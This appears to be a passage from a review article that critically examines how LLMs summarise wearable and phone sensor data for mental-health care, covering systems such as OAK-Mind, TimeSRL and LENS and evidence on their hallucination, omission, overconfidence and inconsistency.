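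### How OAK-Mind infers a change in mood

OAK-Mind is designed to avoid some of these problems by comparing people with themselves. Ji and colleagues gave it each student's PHQ-4 answers from one date, along with phone and wearable data from the two weeks before that date and from two weeks at least 50 days later. The system, which used GPT-5.4 and no training examples, had to infer whether the later score for depression or anxiety had improved, stayed the same or worsened. It has three layers. In the first, separate agents for sleep, activity, mobility and phone use each write four to eight sentences that end in a cautious judgement. A synthesis agent then combines their summaries with the earlier score in one paragraph. Finally, a rating agent relates that paragraph to the two questionnaire items and gives an answer with a short reason.

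Some of the agents' instructions affect their inferences as well as their style. The depression prompts require the agents to treat partial easing as meaningful improvement but include no matching instruction for partial worsening. The rating agent must answer "stable" when the signals are mixed. Ji and colleagues drew the agents' background knowledge from a large collection of papers that another LLM had screened for relevance, not for quality. Much of that literature compares different people, but the agents apply it to changes within one person.

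The tests covered 124 students from GLOBEM and 40 from College Experience. Each student contributed one pair of dates, and the figures are averages over five runs. Balanced accuracy is about 0.33 by chance here because there are three possible answers. The results for depression were:

| Method | GLOBEM: accuracy | GLOBEM: balanced accuracy | College Experience: accuracy | College Experience: balanced accuracy |
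|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "stable" | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 prompted directly | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate conventionally trained model | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| OAK-Mind without the rating agent | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Full OAK-Mind | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

On every reported measure, GPT-5.4 on its own scored the same as a rule that ignores the sensor data and always answers "stable", which suggests that it gave that answer to nearly everyone. OAK-Mind detected changes that direct prompting missed. On GLOBEM, it was right about roughly 69 of the 124 students, 14 more than always answering "stable" would have been, and wrong about the other 55.

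The samples are so small that sampling error alone could shift an accuracy of 0.56 by about 9 percentage points either way with 124 students, and an accuracy of 0.52 by about 15 points with 40. OAK-Mind's lead over the best trained model on College Experience amounts to fewer than two students. For anxiety, OAK-Mind scored 0.45 on GLOBEM, compared with 0.42 for always answering "stable", and 0.48 on College Experience, compared with 0.35.

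The version without the rating agent is especially relevant to clinical summaries because its output, a paragraph about behaviour that ends in a judgement on mood, is much like what Ruth's psychiatrist would receive. On GLOBEM, its judgements on depression were less accurate than always answering "stable", although its balanced accuracy was above chance. Relating the paragraph to the questionnaire items raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.56. Knowledge from the literature added much less, since accuracy was already 0.53 without it.

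### One participant, two conclusions

Ji and colleagues also describe one GLOBEM participant whose depression score was zero on both dates. They compared the full system with a variant in which a single agent analysed all four kinds of behaviour together. Both versions reported worse sleep, some improvement in activity and mobility, and irregular phone use. The full system's output presented these as mixed signals and correctly described the participant as stable. The variant's output stated that the daytime gains "do not outweigh the sleep deterioration" and that depression had worsened.

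The disagreement was about how much weight to give to sleep, which the sensor data cannot be used to settle. A clinician who received only the variant's account could have checked every statement about sleep and movement, found them all correct, and still reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers selected this case to show the benefit of separate agents, and the full system was more accurate overall on GLOBEM (0.56 against 0.46). But its correct answer here was also partly due to the rule that mixed signals count as stable. The same rule would produce a wrong answer for a patient whose worsening sleep was the first sign of a relapse.

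The accuracy of the descriptions is also unknown. Ji and colleagues scored only the final answers and state that they did not assess whether the narratives describe the data correctly or interpret symptoms soundly. One narrative that they published in full counts "less data loss" among the signs of improvement, although a student may just have remembered to charge the watch. It also refers to many missing nights in the first period, even though the researchers say that they kept only complete 14-day records. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

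### Can personal baselines and better models close the gap?

Developers can reasonably respond to these problems by comparing patients with their own past, combining several kinds of data and using better models. Each of these helps to some extent.

Personal baselines deal with the problem in the example of Dan, Eva and Farid, because a system that has a record of Farid's usual hours at home won't treat them as a change. In GLOBEM, algorithms trained on students in one year and tested on the same students in another scored at most 0.573, slightly above the 0.547 for an unseen year. Feng and colleagues report much larger gains, with some models improving by more than 0.3 on macro-F1 when they also received information about which student the data came from.

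However, that gain may not come from detecting change. If a student usually reports moderate symptoms, a model given the student's identity can raise its score by predicting "moderate" again. Such a prediction would add little for a clinician who already knows the patient. Personal models also need enough data from each patient, including some from periods of illness, and a new patient has none. And a baseline shows only that a week was unusual. Ruth's earlier records show that 19 hours a day at home is a lot for her, but not whether the cause is depression or her ankle.

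Combining data may help because different causes may leave different traces. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) imagine two students who both move less, use their phones late at night and sleep badly. One is becoming depressed, and the other is preparing for exams and will soon return to normal. The researchers argue that a model could tell them apart by the order in which the changes began, how long they lasted and how they fitted the student's routine. This seems plausible for exams, which end on a known date, but the clinician may read the summary before the student's routine returns to normal.

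Several data streams can also agree without adding much evidence. A sprained ankle reduces steps, outings and distance travelled. If three agents each report a decline, their combined summary may look well supported, even though the same injury caused all three declines.

TimeSRL, published in May 2026, is a good test of how much improved training can achieve. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, summarises two weeks of data, then predicts an anxiety or depression score from 0 to 6 using only that summary. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each example, and each attempt earns a reward based on how close the predicted score is to the true one. An exact answer earns 1, an error of one point about 0.71 and an error of two points about 0.25. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely, so the model learns to write summaries that lead to accurate scores.

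The model's average error on GLOBEM years it had not trained on was 1.24 points for anxiety and 1.22 for depression, compared with 1.28 and 1.26 for the best earlier methods. These improvements were statistically significant, but each was 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Fan and colleagues don't report the error from giving every student the same score, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the sensor data. A common cut-off for following up possible depression is 3, and an average error of 1.2 points can easily put someone on the wrong side of it.

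TimeSRL carried over to new settings better than competing methods. When Fan and colleagues trained it on College Experience and tested it on GLOBEM, its error for depression was 1.43, compared with 3.19 for the strongest earlier method. This supports the view that descriptions of behaviour generalise better than raw numbers.

In the same experiments, however, LLMs without the special training made worse predictions in every comparison when they had to write a summary first. GPT-5.0's error for depression on GLOBEM rose from 1.63 to 1.92 when it had to rely on its own summary instead of the data. Clinicians who read only a summary are in a similar position, though they also know the patient.

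In one example, a student's record from May 2020 contained many days at home, little contact with other people and one very short night. The student's true anxiety score was 1. GPT-5.0's summary described the pattern as recurrent hyperarousal, avoidance and social withdrawal, and the model predicted a score of 4. Qwen3-4B without the training predicted 6. The trained Qwen3-4B described the bad night as an isolated disruption and correctly predicted 1. None of the published excerpts from the three summaries mentions the pandemic, which had closed much of the country that spring and was the most obvious reason for staying at home.

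Fan and colleagues caution that their training method rewards summaries for being useful for prediction, which doesn't guarantee that they are faithful or clinically complete. Most of the evidence also comes from students' questionnaire answers, so we can infer little from it about patients with severe illness. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may well extract more from the same data, but they still can't find a sprained ankle or a new baby in it unless someone records it.

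The clinicians Adler and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted sensor data as a starting point for questions of this kind. One had treated a seven-year-old who insisted that she stayed in bed all night, although her mother said she was always tired. A wrist sensor showed that the girl was awake at night. She was playing with the dogs, but the sensor data alone might have suggested anxiety or insomnia. The clinician asked her mother to move the dogs out of the bedroom, and two weeks later the girl was sleeping well.

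## Hallucination: statements the data do not support

The wrong conclusion in Ji and colleagues' example came from correct statements about sleep and movement. A narrative can also contain statements that the data given to the model don't support, which researchers call hallucinations. Suppose the paragraph about Ruth had included these two sentences:

> Ruth slept about 4 hours a night. She has been feeling guilty and has lost her appetite.

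Ruth's record shows 6 hours 10 minutes, so anyone who opens it can quickly see that the figure is wrong. A wrong trend ("her sleep improved") is just as easy to catch. The statement about guilt and appetite is harder to check because no device recorded either, so only Ruth can say whether it is true.

Omissions are a related fault. The paragraph about Ruth doesn't mention the two nights when her watch was on its charger. This isn't strictly a hallucination, because the text makes no claim about those nights, but the omission can make a correct average misleading.

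### Faithful to the data or true of the patient

A statement is faithful if it matches the data the model received, and true if it matches the patient's life. It can be either without the other:

| | True of Ruth | False of Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the data** | "She averaged 6 hours 10 minutes over 12 recorded nights." | "She averaged 5 hours 17 minutes", if the software stored the two missing nights as zeros |
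| **Not faithful to the data** | "She has lost her appetite", if she happens to have lost it | "She slept about 4 hours a night." |

Comparing the summary with the record tests only whether the summary is faithful to the record. In the top right cell, the LLM made no mistake, and a reviewer who made this comparison would approve its sentence. The guess about appetite has the opposite problem, because it happens to be right but the data don't support it. Ruth would confirm it, and her psychiatrist might then trust the next such sentence more, although the data would support it no better.

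Some studies of hallucination compare the AI-written text with the sensor data, and others compare it with what patients reported about themselves, so their "accuracy" figures may not be comparable.

### How well models read the numbers

Englhardt, Ma and colleagues (2023) reported an early measurement, now mainly of historical interest, in *From Classification to Clinical Insights*. They asked four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training, and PaLM 2) to describe trends in tables of 16 measures over 28 days from the GLOBEM student study. Fifteen graders, who were not required to know about mental health, checked 120 responses from each model against the tables and plots. GPT-4 cited numbers correctly about 75% of the time.

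The 75% figure is a share of whole responses, and a single wrong number was enough to fail a response. If a typical response cited ten numbers and the errors were independent, about 97% of the individual numbers would have been right. The graders were also told to ignore any conclusions about mental health, so the 75% does not measure whether the responses included invented symptoms.

In another experiment, the same team asked the models to classify 90 samples as depressed or not, half of them from students whose PHQ-4 score was zero. When the prompt included the official diagnostic criteria for depression, GPT-4 classified 89 of the 90 as depressed. The criteria were accurate and relevant, but they seem to have biased the model toward finding depression.

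The newest models rarely misread numbers when the questions are simple. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) generated 45 days of wearable data for ten synthetic people, so that the right answers were known, and asked 100 questions about totals, averages, trends and comparisons. With the whole record in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98% correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 96%. Gemini 4 Neon answered 82% correctly, and all 18 misses were runs that reached the output limit before giving an answer.

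Smaller open models did worse, but clinics may have reasons to use them. Xu and colleagues ran LENS on their own computers so that no patient data went to an outside company. Llama 3.3 70B answered 63% of the questions correctly. Some of these models' errors would be easy to miss in a narrative. One synthetic person's phone and watch counted many of the same steps, and gpt-oss-120b added the two counts together, reporting 11,405 steps instead of 7,409. Another person had no step data for three days out of seven, so the right answer to a question about the week's total was "unknown". Mistral Small 3.1 answered 35,677, which didn't match the sum of the four recorded days (29,680) either.

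The three newest models answered "unknown" every time the data could not support an answer, while Llama 3.3 70B never did. In a variant of the test, Kodathala and colleagues had a separate program do the arithmetic and pass on the result with a note that the true total was unknown because days were missing. Llama 3.3 70B still reported the partial sum as the week's total.

Scores were much lower on PHIA, an older set of questions covering four simulated users. Claude Fable 5.2 got 67% right, GPT-6.2 Astra 65% and Gemini 4 Neon 43%. Some answers were marked wrong because of differing definitions. For instance, the reference answers sometimes count time in bed as sleep, while a model might reasonably count only time asleep. Similarly, a psychiatrist who reads "slept 6 hours" can't tell from that sentence whether it means time in bed or time asleep.

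Records from real people are harder. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 people, each with up to 500 days of daily values. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Fourteen models, all older than those in AskWearables' top group, scored between 19.6% and 72.9%. Most did better at interpreting health patterns than at calculating from the data. GPT-5.4 scored 51%, or 71% when it could run Python code.

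One of their comparisons suggests that some hallucinations occur when a model relies on what is usually true of people. The researchers asked how strongly two measures were related in a particular person's data. GPT-5.4 was right 63% of the time for pairs that are related almost by definition, such as steps and active calories, but 15% of the time for pairs that were just as strongly related but had to be read from the data, such as resting heart rate and stress. It apparently answered from general patterns. The second group of questions was small. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did almost equally well on both groups (98% and 94%), so this weakness isn't inherent in LLMs, but a model that has it would tend to describe Ruth as a typical person who stays at home a lot.

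Running code helps LLMs much less with inference than with calculation. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had 16 LLMs write Python programs to analyse health data from 16 datasets, including GLOBEM. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 for calculating statistics, but 0.50 for finding when an event occurred, 0.43 for classifying a bodily state such as a sleep stage, and 0.57 for inferring a characteristic or condition of the person. On that last kind of task, a naive baseline scored 0.45, and specialised models scored 0.86 on the subset with published results.

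So wrong figures are becoming rarer, at least where developers use current models or leave the arithmetic to code, but better arithmetic won't remove an unsupported sentence about guilt.

### Unsupported causes added to correct figures

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this second fault in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They selected days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student, and gave three small LLMs (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano) the data for that day and the two before it. The models wrote 14,922 explanations. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked each one for 16 possible faults, such as naming a cause that the data didn't support or inferring a psychological state.

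Explanations written with an ordinary prompt averaged between two and three of the 16 faults. The models almost never got the order of events wrong. Typically, they described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue, a disrupted routine or social withdrawal. Across the three datasets, the judge recorded failures in 30% to 39% of the checks on causes and 17% to 22% of those on diagnoses and psychological states.

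The ordinary prompt asked what might have caused the unusual day, which probably encouraged the model to name a cause. A system told only to summarise might do so less often. The scores also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers rated 100 explanations themselves and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any fault, which shows that the line between faulty and sound explanations is unclear even to people who helped to define it.

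A stricter prompt to keep to the evidence, mention missing data and separate observation from inference reduced the average to about one and a half faults. The effect was large for GPT-5 nano, whose scores fell by about 60%, and small for Qwen.

More data also reduced the faults in two of the datasets. In the third, StudentLife, the extra data included the student's own classes and deadlines, and the score hardly changed (0.170 with the least data and 0.168 with the most). Knowing about an exam could reduce a model's need to guess, but Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details give it material for a plausible story without showing that the story is right. A deadline in Ruth's calendar would make "stress at work" sound well founded even though the actual cause was her painful ankle.

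### Fluent summaries that miss abnormal readings

Omissions are harder to count, because someone first has to decide what a summary should have mentioned. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, used fixed rules for this. Their data came from people with dementia whose homes contained sensors and who measured their vital signs. A heart rate below 50 or above 90, for example, counted as abnormal. The researchers then checked how many abnormal readings the summaries of 100 patient-days reported, and had an LLM rate the clarity of the writing from 1 to 5. Three of the nine set-ups show the pattern:

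| What the model received | Model | Abnormal readings reported | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings as text | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 4.0 |
| Summary statistics and flags for abnormal values | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 4.0 |
| Plots marked with the thresholds | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 2.7 |

The set-up that missed every abnormal reading tied for the best clarity score, while the one that found the most scored lower. Llama 3 8B left out two thirds of the abnormal values even when the input flagged them.

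The counting was strict. A summary had to name the vital sign and call it high, low or abnormal, so "heart rate of 104" might not have counted, although a clinician would have understood it. Some omissions would also be good editing, since a heart rate of 91 after climbing the stairs is not news. But Shukla and colleagues also looked for readings that stayed abnormal for at least 30 minutes, and none of the four models that received raw text reported any of these. (Every score on this measure is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that the test contained very few such episodes, perhaps only five.)

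In the table, the model given plots was stronger than the model given numbers, so the results don't show that plots are better. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 51% with numbers and 37% with plots.

### How LENS learned to describe guilt

In the studies above, reporting a symptom that the data do not support counts as a fault. But LENS, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, is designed to report on guilt, appetite and suicidal thoughts, none of which a sensor measured.

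This follows from how the researchers obtained their training examples. They had sensor data from 258 people with major depression, but no descriptions of those people's states for a model to learn from. They did have 50,957 completed questionnaires, so they turned the answers into prose:

1. A patient rated each symptom from 0 to 100. A program converted ratings up to 25 into "not at all", 26 to 50 into "sometimes", 51 to 75 into "often" and anything higher into "constantly".
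2. The program put that word into a fixed sentence about the symptom and joined the sentences into a summary.
3. An LLM, Qwen2.5-14B, rewrote the summary in more natural language, with instructions to keep every severity level.
4. Three smaller LLMs compared the new version with the original. If their average score was 20 out of 25 or lower, or their average confidence was 0.8 or lower, the first LLM had to try again.

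Xu and colleagues paired each finished summary with the sensor data from the four hours before the questionnaire and trained LENS to generate the summary from that data. For a new patient, LENS receives only the watch and phone data, without a questionnaire. It predicts what the patient would have answered, but its output reads like a report of actual answers.

The sensor data can roughly reflect sleep trouble and moving more slowly than usual, but not low self-worth, appetite or thoughts of self-harm.

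The training texts could also misstate the patient's own answers. If someone rated thoughts of self-harm or of wishing to be dead at 20 out of 100, step 1 turned this into "not at all". A model that learned perfectly from such examples would write that a patient had no suicidal thoughts when the patient had reported low-level ones in the questionnaire.

Xu and colleagues could reply that a prediction isn't a fabrication. If people who move less and sleep badly report more guilt, sensor data provide some evidence of guilt, even though no sensor measures it. That is reasonable. If LENS were right about guilt nine times out of ten, a clinician would want to know what it predicted, so the main question is how accurate its predictions are.

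### Scoring a narrative by hand

To measure this, Xu and colleagues used a score they call presence alignment. An LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the generated narrative and the reference text based on the patient's answers. For each of 14 categories, it records whether each text describes the symptom as present and how severe it is, from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe). The score uses only symptoms that at least one of the texts describes as present. If J is the set of those symptoms and w is the weight each one earns, then

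S = (sum of w over all symptoms in J) ÷ (number of symptoms in J)

A symptom earns 1 if the severities match, 0.75 if they are one level apart and 0.25 if they are two levels apart. It earns 0 if only one of the texts describes it as present. Here is an invented narrative with four symptoms:

| Symptom | Patient's answer | Narrative | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Severe (3) | Severe (3) | 1 |
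| Low mood | Moderate (2) | Mild (1) | 0.75 |
| Poor concentration | Severe (3) | Mild (1) | 0.25 |
| Guilt | Absent (0) | Moderate (2) | 0 |

The score is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A narrative with two perfect matches and either two invented symptoms or two omitted ones would also score 0.5. The formula weights all symptoms equally, so missing suicidal thoughts lowers the score no more than missing a change in appetite.

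The reference is the patient's own account, so the score measures how accurately the narrative describes the patient (as far as a questionnaire can capture it), not how faithful it is to the sensor data. A narrative stating that the sensors can't detect guilt would score 0 for that symptom whenever the patient had reported any, while a guess would usually score higher.

LENS scored 0.601 on full narratives. An untrained model given the sensor readings as text scored 0.372, and a larger untrained model given them as plots scored 0.579.

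The paper does not report what a narrative could score without any sensor data, which we would need to know to judge whether 0.601 is good. Its table of how often participants gave each answer allows a rough estimate. Participants were tired "often" in 35.5% of the questionnaires, "constantly" in 35.9% and "sometimes" in 17.4%. A program that wrote "often tired" about everyone would score 1 when the answer was "often" and 0.75 when it was "constantly" or "sometimes", for an average of 0.75 on fatigue.

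Seven of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms are common enough in this group for the same method to work, with an average of about 0.65. If the program also marked the two rarer symptoms, slowed movement and suicidal thoughts, as absent, its overall score would be about 0.60.

LENS's score was almost exactly the same, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The estimate covers nine symptoms and the whole study, while LENS's score covers 14 categories and only the 40 participants set aside for testing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that LENS is no better than a form letter, but it does show that 0.6 is a modest score in a group where nearly everyone is tired and most people feel low.

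The form letter would also be dangerous because it would state in every case that the person had no suicidal thoughts. Participants reported such thoughts at least "sometimes" in nearly 9% of questionnaires, even though the study had excluded people who were actively suicidal.

### The sensor-swap test

Xu and colleagues checked whether LENS uses its sensor data at all. They shuffled the data among the participants in the test group, so that LENS wrote each narrative from another person's readings, and then scored the narrative against the original participant's answers. If LENS had only learned to write typical narratives, the swap would not change the scores.

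| | Patient's own data | Another person's data |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (ROUGE-L) | 0.410 | 0.408 |
| Presence alignment | 0.601 | 0.480 |

ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. The score was nearly the same whether a narrative described the right patient or the wrong one, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Many studies of generated text still rely on similar measures.

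Presence alignment fell by 0.121, or 20%, when LENS was given another patient's sensor data. Xu and colleagues take this as direct evidence that LENS bases its clinical content on the sensor signals. The fall shows that the signals have an effect, but LENS kept about 80% of its score with the wrong patient's data. It still scored higher than the untrained text model did with the right patient's data (0.480 against 0.372).

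Most of this probably comes from what LENS learned about the group as a whole. All the participants had major depression and answered the same questions, so a description of one will often fit another. A further comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers trained the text model on the same examples without the special encoder, its score rose from 0.372 to 0.583. Adding the encoder raised the score only to 0.601, although it made a much larger difference to the wording of answers about single symptoms.

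The 80% that remained after the swap isn't all guesswork, since some of the swapped readings must have come from people in a similar state. The lost 20% may not reflect what a clinician wants to know, either. Because the swap was between people, the drop could come from stable differences between them rather than changes within one person. The researchers could have tested for such changes by swapping readings from different days of the same person. If the score had stayed the same, LENS would be describing what a patient is usually like rather than how they have been lately.

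### What 13 experts made of the narratives

Xu and colleagues also asked 13 people with a mental health background to rate 117 narratives, nine each, from LENS and the two untrained models. The raters were six psychologists, five therapists, a health coach and a researcher. They saw each narrative next to a table of 12 symptoms as the patient had reported them, and ticked which symptoms the narrative mentioned and which it described with the right severity. Xu and colleagues converted the counts into scores from 1 to 5.

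LENS scored 4.23 for mentioning symptoms, where 4 means 8 to 11 of the 12 were mentioned. It scored 2.61 for accuracy, where 2 means "substantial discrepancy" (3 to 5 symptoms right) and 3 means "partial agreement" (6 or 7 right). A typical LENS narrative therefore covered most of the symptoms but got the severity right for only about half of them or fewer. The model that received plots scored about the same (4.46 and 2.69), and the one that received text scored lower on both measures (2.97 and 1.53). The experts also rated usefulness and cohesion, but the paper's figures for these are inconsistent.

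This gap between coverage and accuracy shows the risk of aiming for completeness. A narrative that has to address every symptom will look thorough, but it will include many statements for which the model had little evidence. For example, the instructions for the untrained text model required it to use only the sensor data, but also to cover self-criticism, appetite and thoughts of self-harm.

Nobody wrote narratives by hand for comparison, so we don't know how an experienced clinician would have scored with the same sensor data. In a related task, people did somewhat better than models. Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring*, report that graduate students in clinical psychology rated summaries of 30 people's posts without knowing who or what had written them. Summaries by fellow students scored 3.75 out of 5 for factual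 consistency, and those from two systems based on the now very old Llama 2 scored 3.35 and 3.08. Reviewers found the models' summaries more exhaustive but more generic. Even the students' score was not perfect, and they were summarizing posts, which, unlike step counts, contain people's own words about how they feel.

The experts who rated LENS could spot its errors because they had the patient's answers, which a psychiatrist reading such a narrative before an appointment does not have. Xu and colleagues want qualified experts to review every output, but a reviewer cannot check statements about guilt or appetite against the sensor record, so the review has to include asking the patient.

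## Overconfidence: wording stronger than the evidence

Unlike a hallucination, an overconfident statement has some support in the data, but less than its wording implies. Ruth's shorter sleep and extra hours at home are some evidence that her depression is getting worse. "Ruth's depression may be getting worse" fits that evidence, but "Ruth is relapsing" goes well beyond it.

Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) describes an engineer in India who gave the AI model Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a co-worker as a "prime suspect". The engineer's pulse may well have been higher in meetings with that person, but he might also have had coffee just before those meetings, or had to present in them.

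Calibration is the match between how confident a statement sounds and how often such statements are true. If "very likely" stands for about 90% and a system writes it in 100 narratives, roughly 90 of those statements should be true. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A reader can't detect this from a single narrative, because even a well-calibrated 90% statement is wrong one time in ten. Detecting it requires comparing many statements with what patients reported.

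Researchers often measure the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy as expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then gives 40 answers at 70% confidence and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points.

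### When "don't know" is not an option

The texts used to train LENS have four phrases for how often a patient had a symptom, from "not at all" to "constantly", but none for when the frequency can't be determined from the data. Xu and colleagues didn't need such a phrase to describe completed questionnaires, but LENS needs one when it has only sensor data.

If a patient's sensor data contained no information about fatigue, the best single guess would be "constantly", the most common answer in the study, and it would be wrong 64% of the time. The psychiatrist would read that the patient was constantly tired, with no sign that the phrase came from the group's answers rather than the patient's data.

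Prompts can also make a summary's wording stronger than the evidence. When Xu and colleagues asked a comparison model about single symptoms, they required "one clear answer, no alternative scenarios", although they also told it not to speculate beyond the evidence. In their prompt for full narratives from plots, they told the model to avoid numerical values, which removes figures that a reader could check.

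OAK-Mind can't abstain either. It was right about anxiety in the GLOBEM students 45% of the time, so calibrated wording would present a typical answer as slightly more likely to be wrong than right. But Ji and colleagues don't have it output a probability.

Tests can also miss overconfidence. Lee and colleagues built WearableQA from clear cases, excluding people for whom the answer was ambiguous and results too close to a cut-off. This makes the marking fair, but the scores don't measure whether a model would recognise an ambiguous record. The newest models did answer "unknown" in the AskWearables test when data were missing, but noticing that three days of steps are missing is easier than judging how much a step count can indicate about guilt.

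### A warning that is right one time in four

Even a fairly good detector is usually wrong when it reports something rare. In the LENS data, 8.7% of questionnaire responses reported thoughts of self-harm or of wishing to be dead at least "sometimes". Suppose a detector catches 70% of these responses from sensor data and correctly clears 80% of the rest. Both accuracy figures are invented for this example. For 10,000 responses, the results would be:

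| | Patient reported such thoughts | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector positive | 609 | 1,826 | 2,435 |
| Detector negative | 261 | 7,304 | 7,565 |
| Total | 870 | 9,130 | 10,000 |

Only 609 of the 2,435 positive readings (25%) are right. As with the patients who stayed at home more, most of the positives come from the group without the problem because that group is so much larger.

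Now suppose an LLM turns a positive reading into a sentence:

> The patient has sometimes had thoughts of self-harm.

This would be false three times out of four, and the psychiatrist couldn't tell that from the wording. A calibrated version could read, "Patients with similar readings report such thoughts about 25% of the time, compared with about 9% for the whole group." That is still useful, because the risk is nearly three times as high and asking the patient takes a minute.

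An AI-written summary might report a negative reading as "The patient has had no thoughts of self-harm." This would be right 96.5% of the time, which is less reassuring than it sounds because writing it about everyone would be right 91.3% of the time. It would also appear in the narratives of the 261 patients whom the detector missed.

The chance that a positive reading is right also depends on how common such thoughts are in the group. With the same accuracy, 7% of positive readings would be right in a group where 2% of responses report such thoughts, and 60% would be right where 30% do. Xu and colleagues excluded people who were actively suicidal, so their 8.7% may not apply to an ordinary clinic. A developer who tuned the wording for one group would have to check it again for another.

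### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

There seems to be no published study of the calibration of LLM narratives about sensor data. Even across health care as a whole, the scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions.

Some models rate their own certainty fairly accurately. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. The average calibration error was about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for GPT-4o. Accuracy did not reliably predict calibration. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy (90.4%) but was overconfident, with an error of 9 points. Errors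 also varied by subject, from 4 points for skin conditions to 14 for social and preventive medicine, so an average across medicine is weak evidence about psychiatry. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested what happens when the right answer isn't available. They put 500 exam questions to five models, then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Results for four of the models were:

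| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Stated confidence | Chose "insufficient information" after the change | Stated confidence after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | Almost 100% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, but when the correct answer was removed from the options, it chose a wrong one about four times in five. It became less confident when this happened, but Llama and Mistral did not. The test is somewhat unfair because the questions still contained all the facts. A doctor who knew the answer would want to reply "none of these", which the models could not choose.

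The same team also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely fell. The team counts this as a failure, but the questions were complete and accuracy hardly changed, so a drop in confidence wasn't warranted, at least for GPT-5. Still, the result shows that developers can't rely on a warning in the prompt to correct an overconfident model.

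Confidence may be harder to calibrate in free text than in exam answers. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on explaining radiology findings. The correlation between the models' stated certainty and their accuracy was at most 0.12, and the models expressed high confidence in 88% of the lowest-scoring explanations.

Models that read images have similar problems, which matters for systems that receive sensor data as plots. According to *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), models from several families were overconfident about medical images, and larger versions were no less overconfident. But in Boie and colleagues' test, the full GPT-5 was better calibrated than its smaller versions, so whether size helps may depend on the task.

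Models are also right more often on these exams than on sensor data. A model that is 85% confident on questions it usually gets right is nearly calibrated. A model with the same confidence about changes in depression, but only OAK-Mind's 56% accuracy, would be overconfident by 29 percentage points.

### Asking the same question again

An answer that changes when someone repeats the question is another sign of weak evidence. In January 2026, a Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade the columnist's heart health. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a reprint of the column, reports that the first grade was an F. The grade rose to a D when the columnist added medical records, then varied between F and B with repeated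 asking. Claude's grade varied between C and B−. The columnist's doctor considered the risk of heart attack so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for another fitness test.

This was one person's test of early products, for heart health rather than mental health. OpenAI said it could not replicate the swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently between conversations. ChatGPT also sometimes failed to use the columnist's age or recent blood tests, so its answers weren't all based on the same information. Still, someone who asked only once would have seen a single grade and no sign that asking again could produce one three grades higher.

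More systematic tests give mixed results. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), commercial models inferred users' states several times from the same input, and agreement between runs was 0.93 to 0.99 (1 is perfect) on several measures. But *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes personality assessments in which agreement was often below 0.70, even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from word choice. Ji and colleagues ran OAK-Mind five times at a temperature of 1.2, but average scores can't show how often the answer about a particular student changed.

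A model that gives the same answer on every run can still be wrong. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) used three small models to estimate anxiety and depression scores from short recordings of 111 people in Scotland talking about life in lockdown. Two of the models produced closely matching estimates over three runs (agreement of 0.89 or higher), but those estimates correlated only moderately with the speakers' own questionnaire scores, at 0.38 to 0.56.

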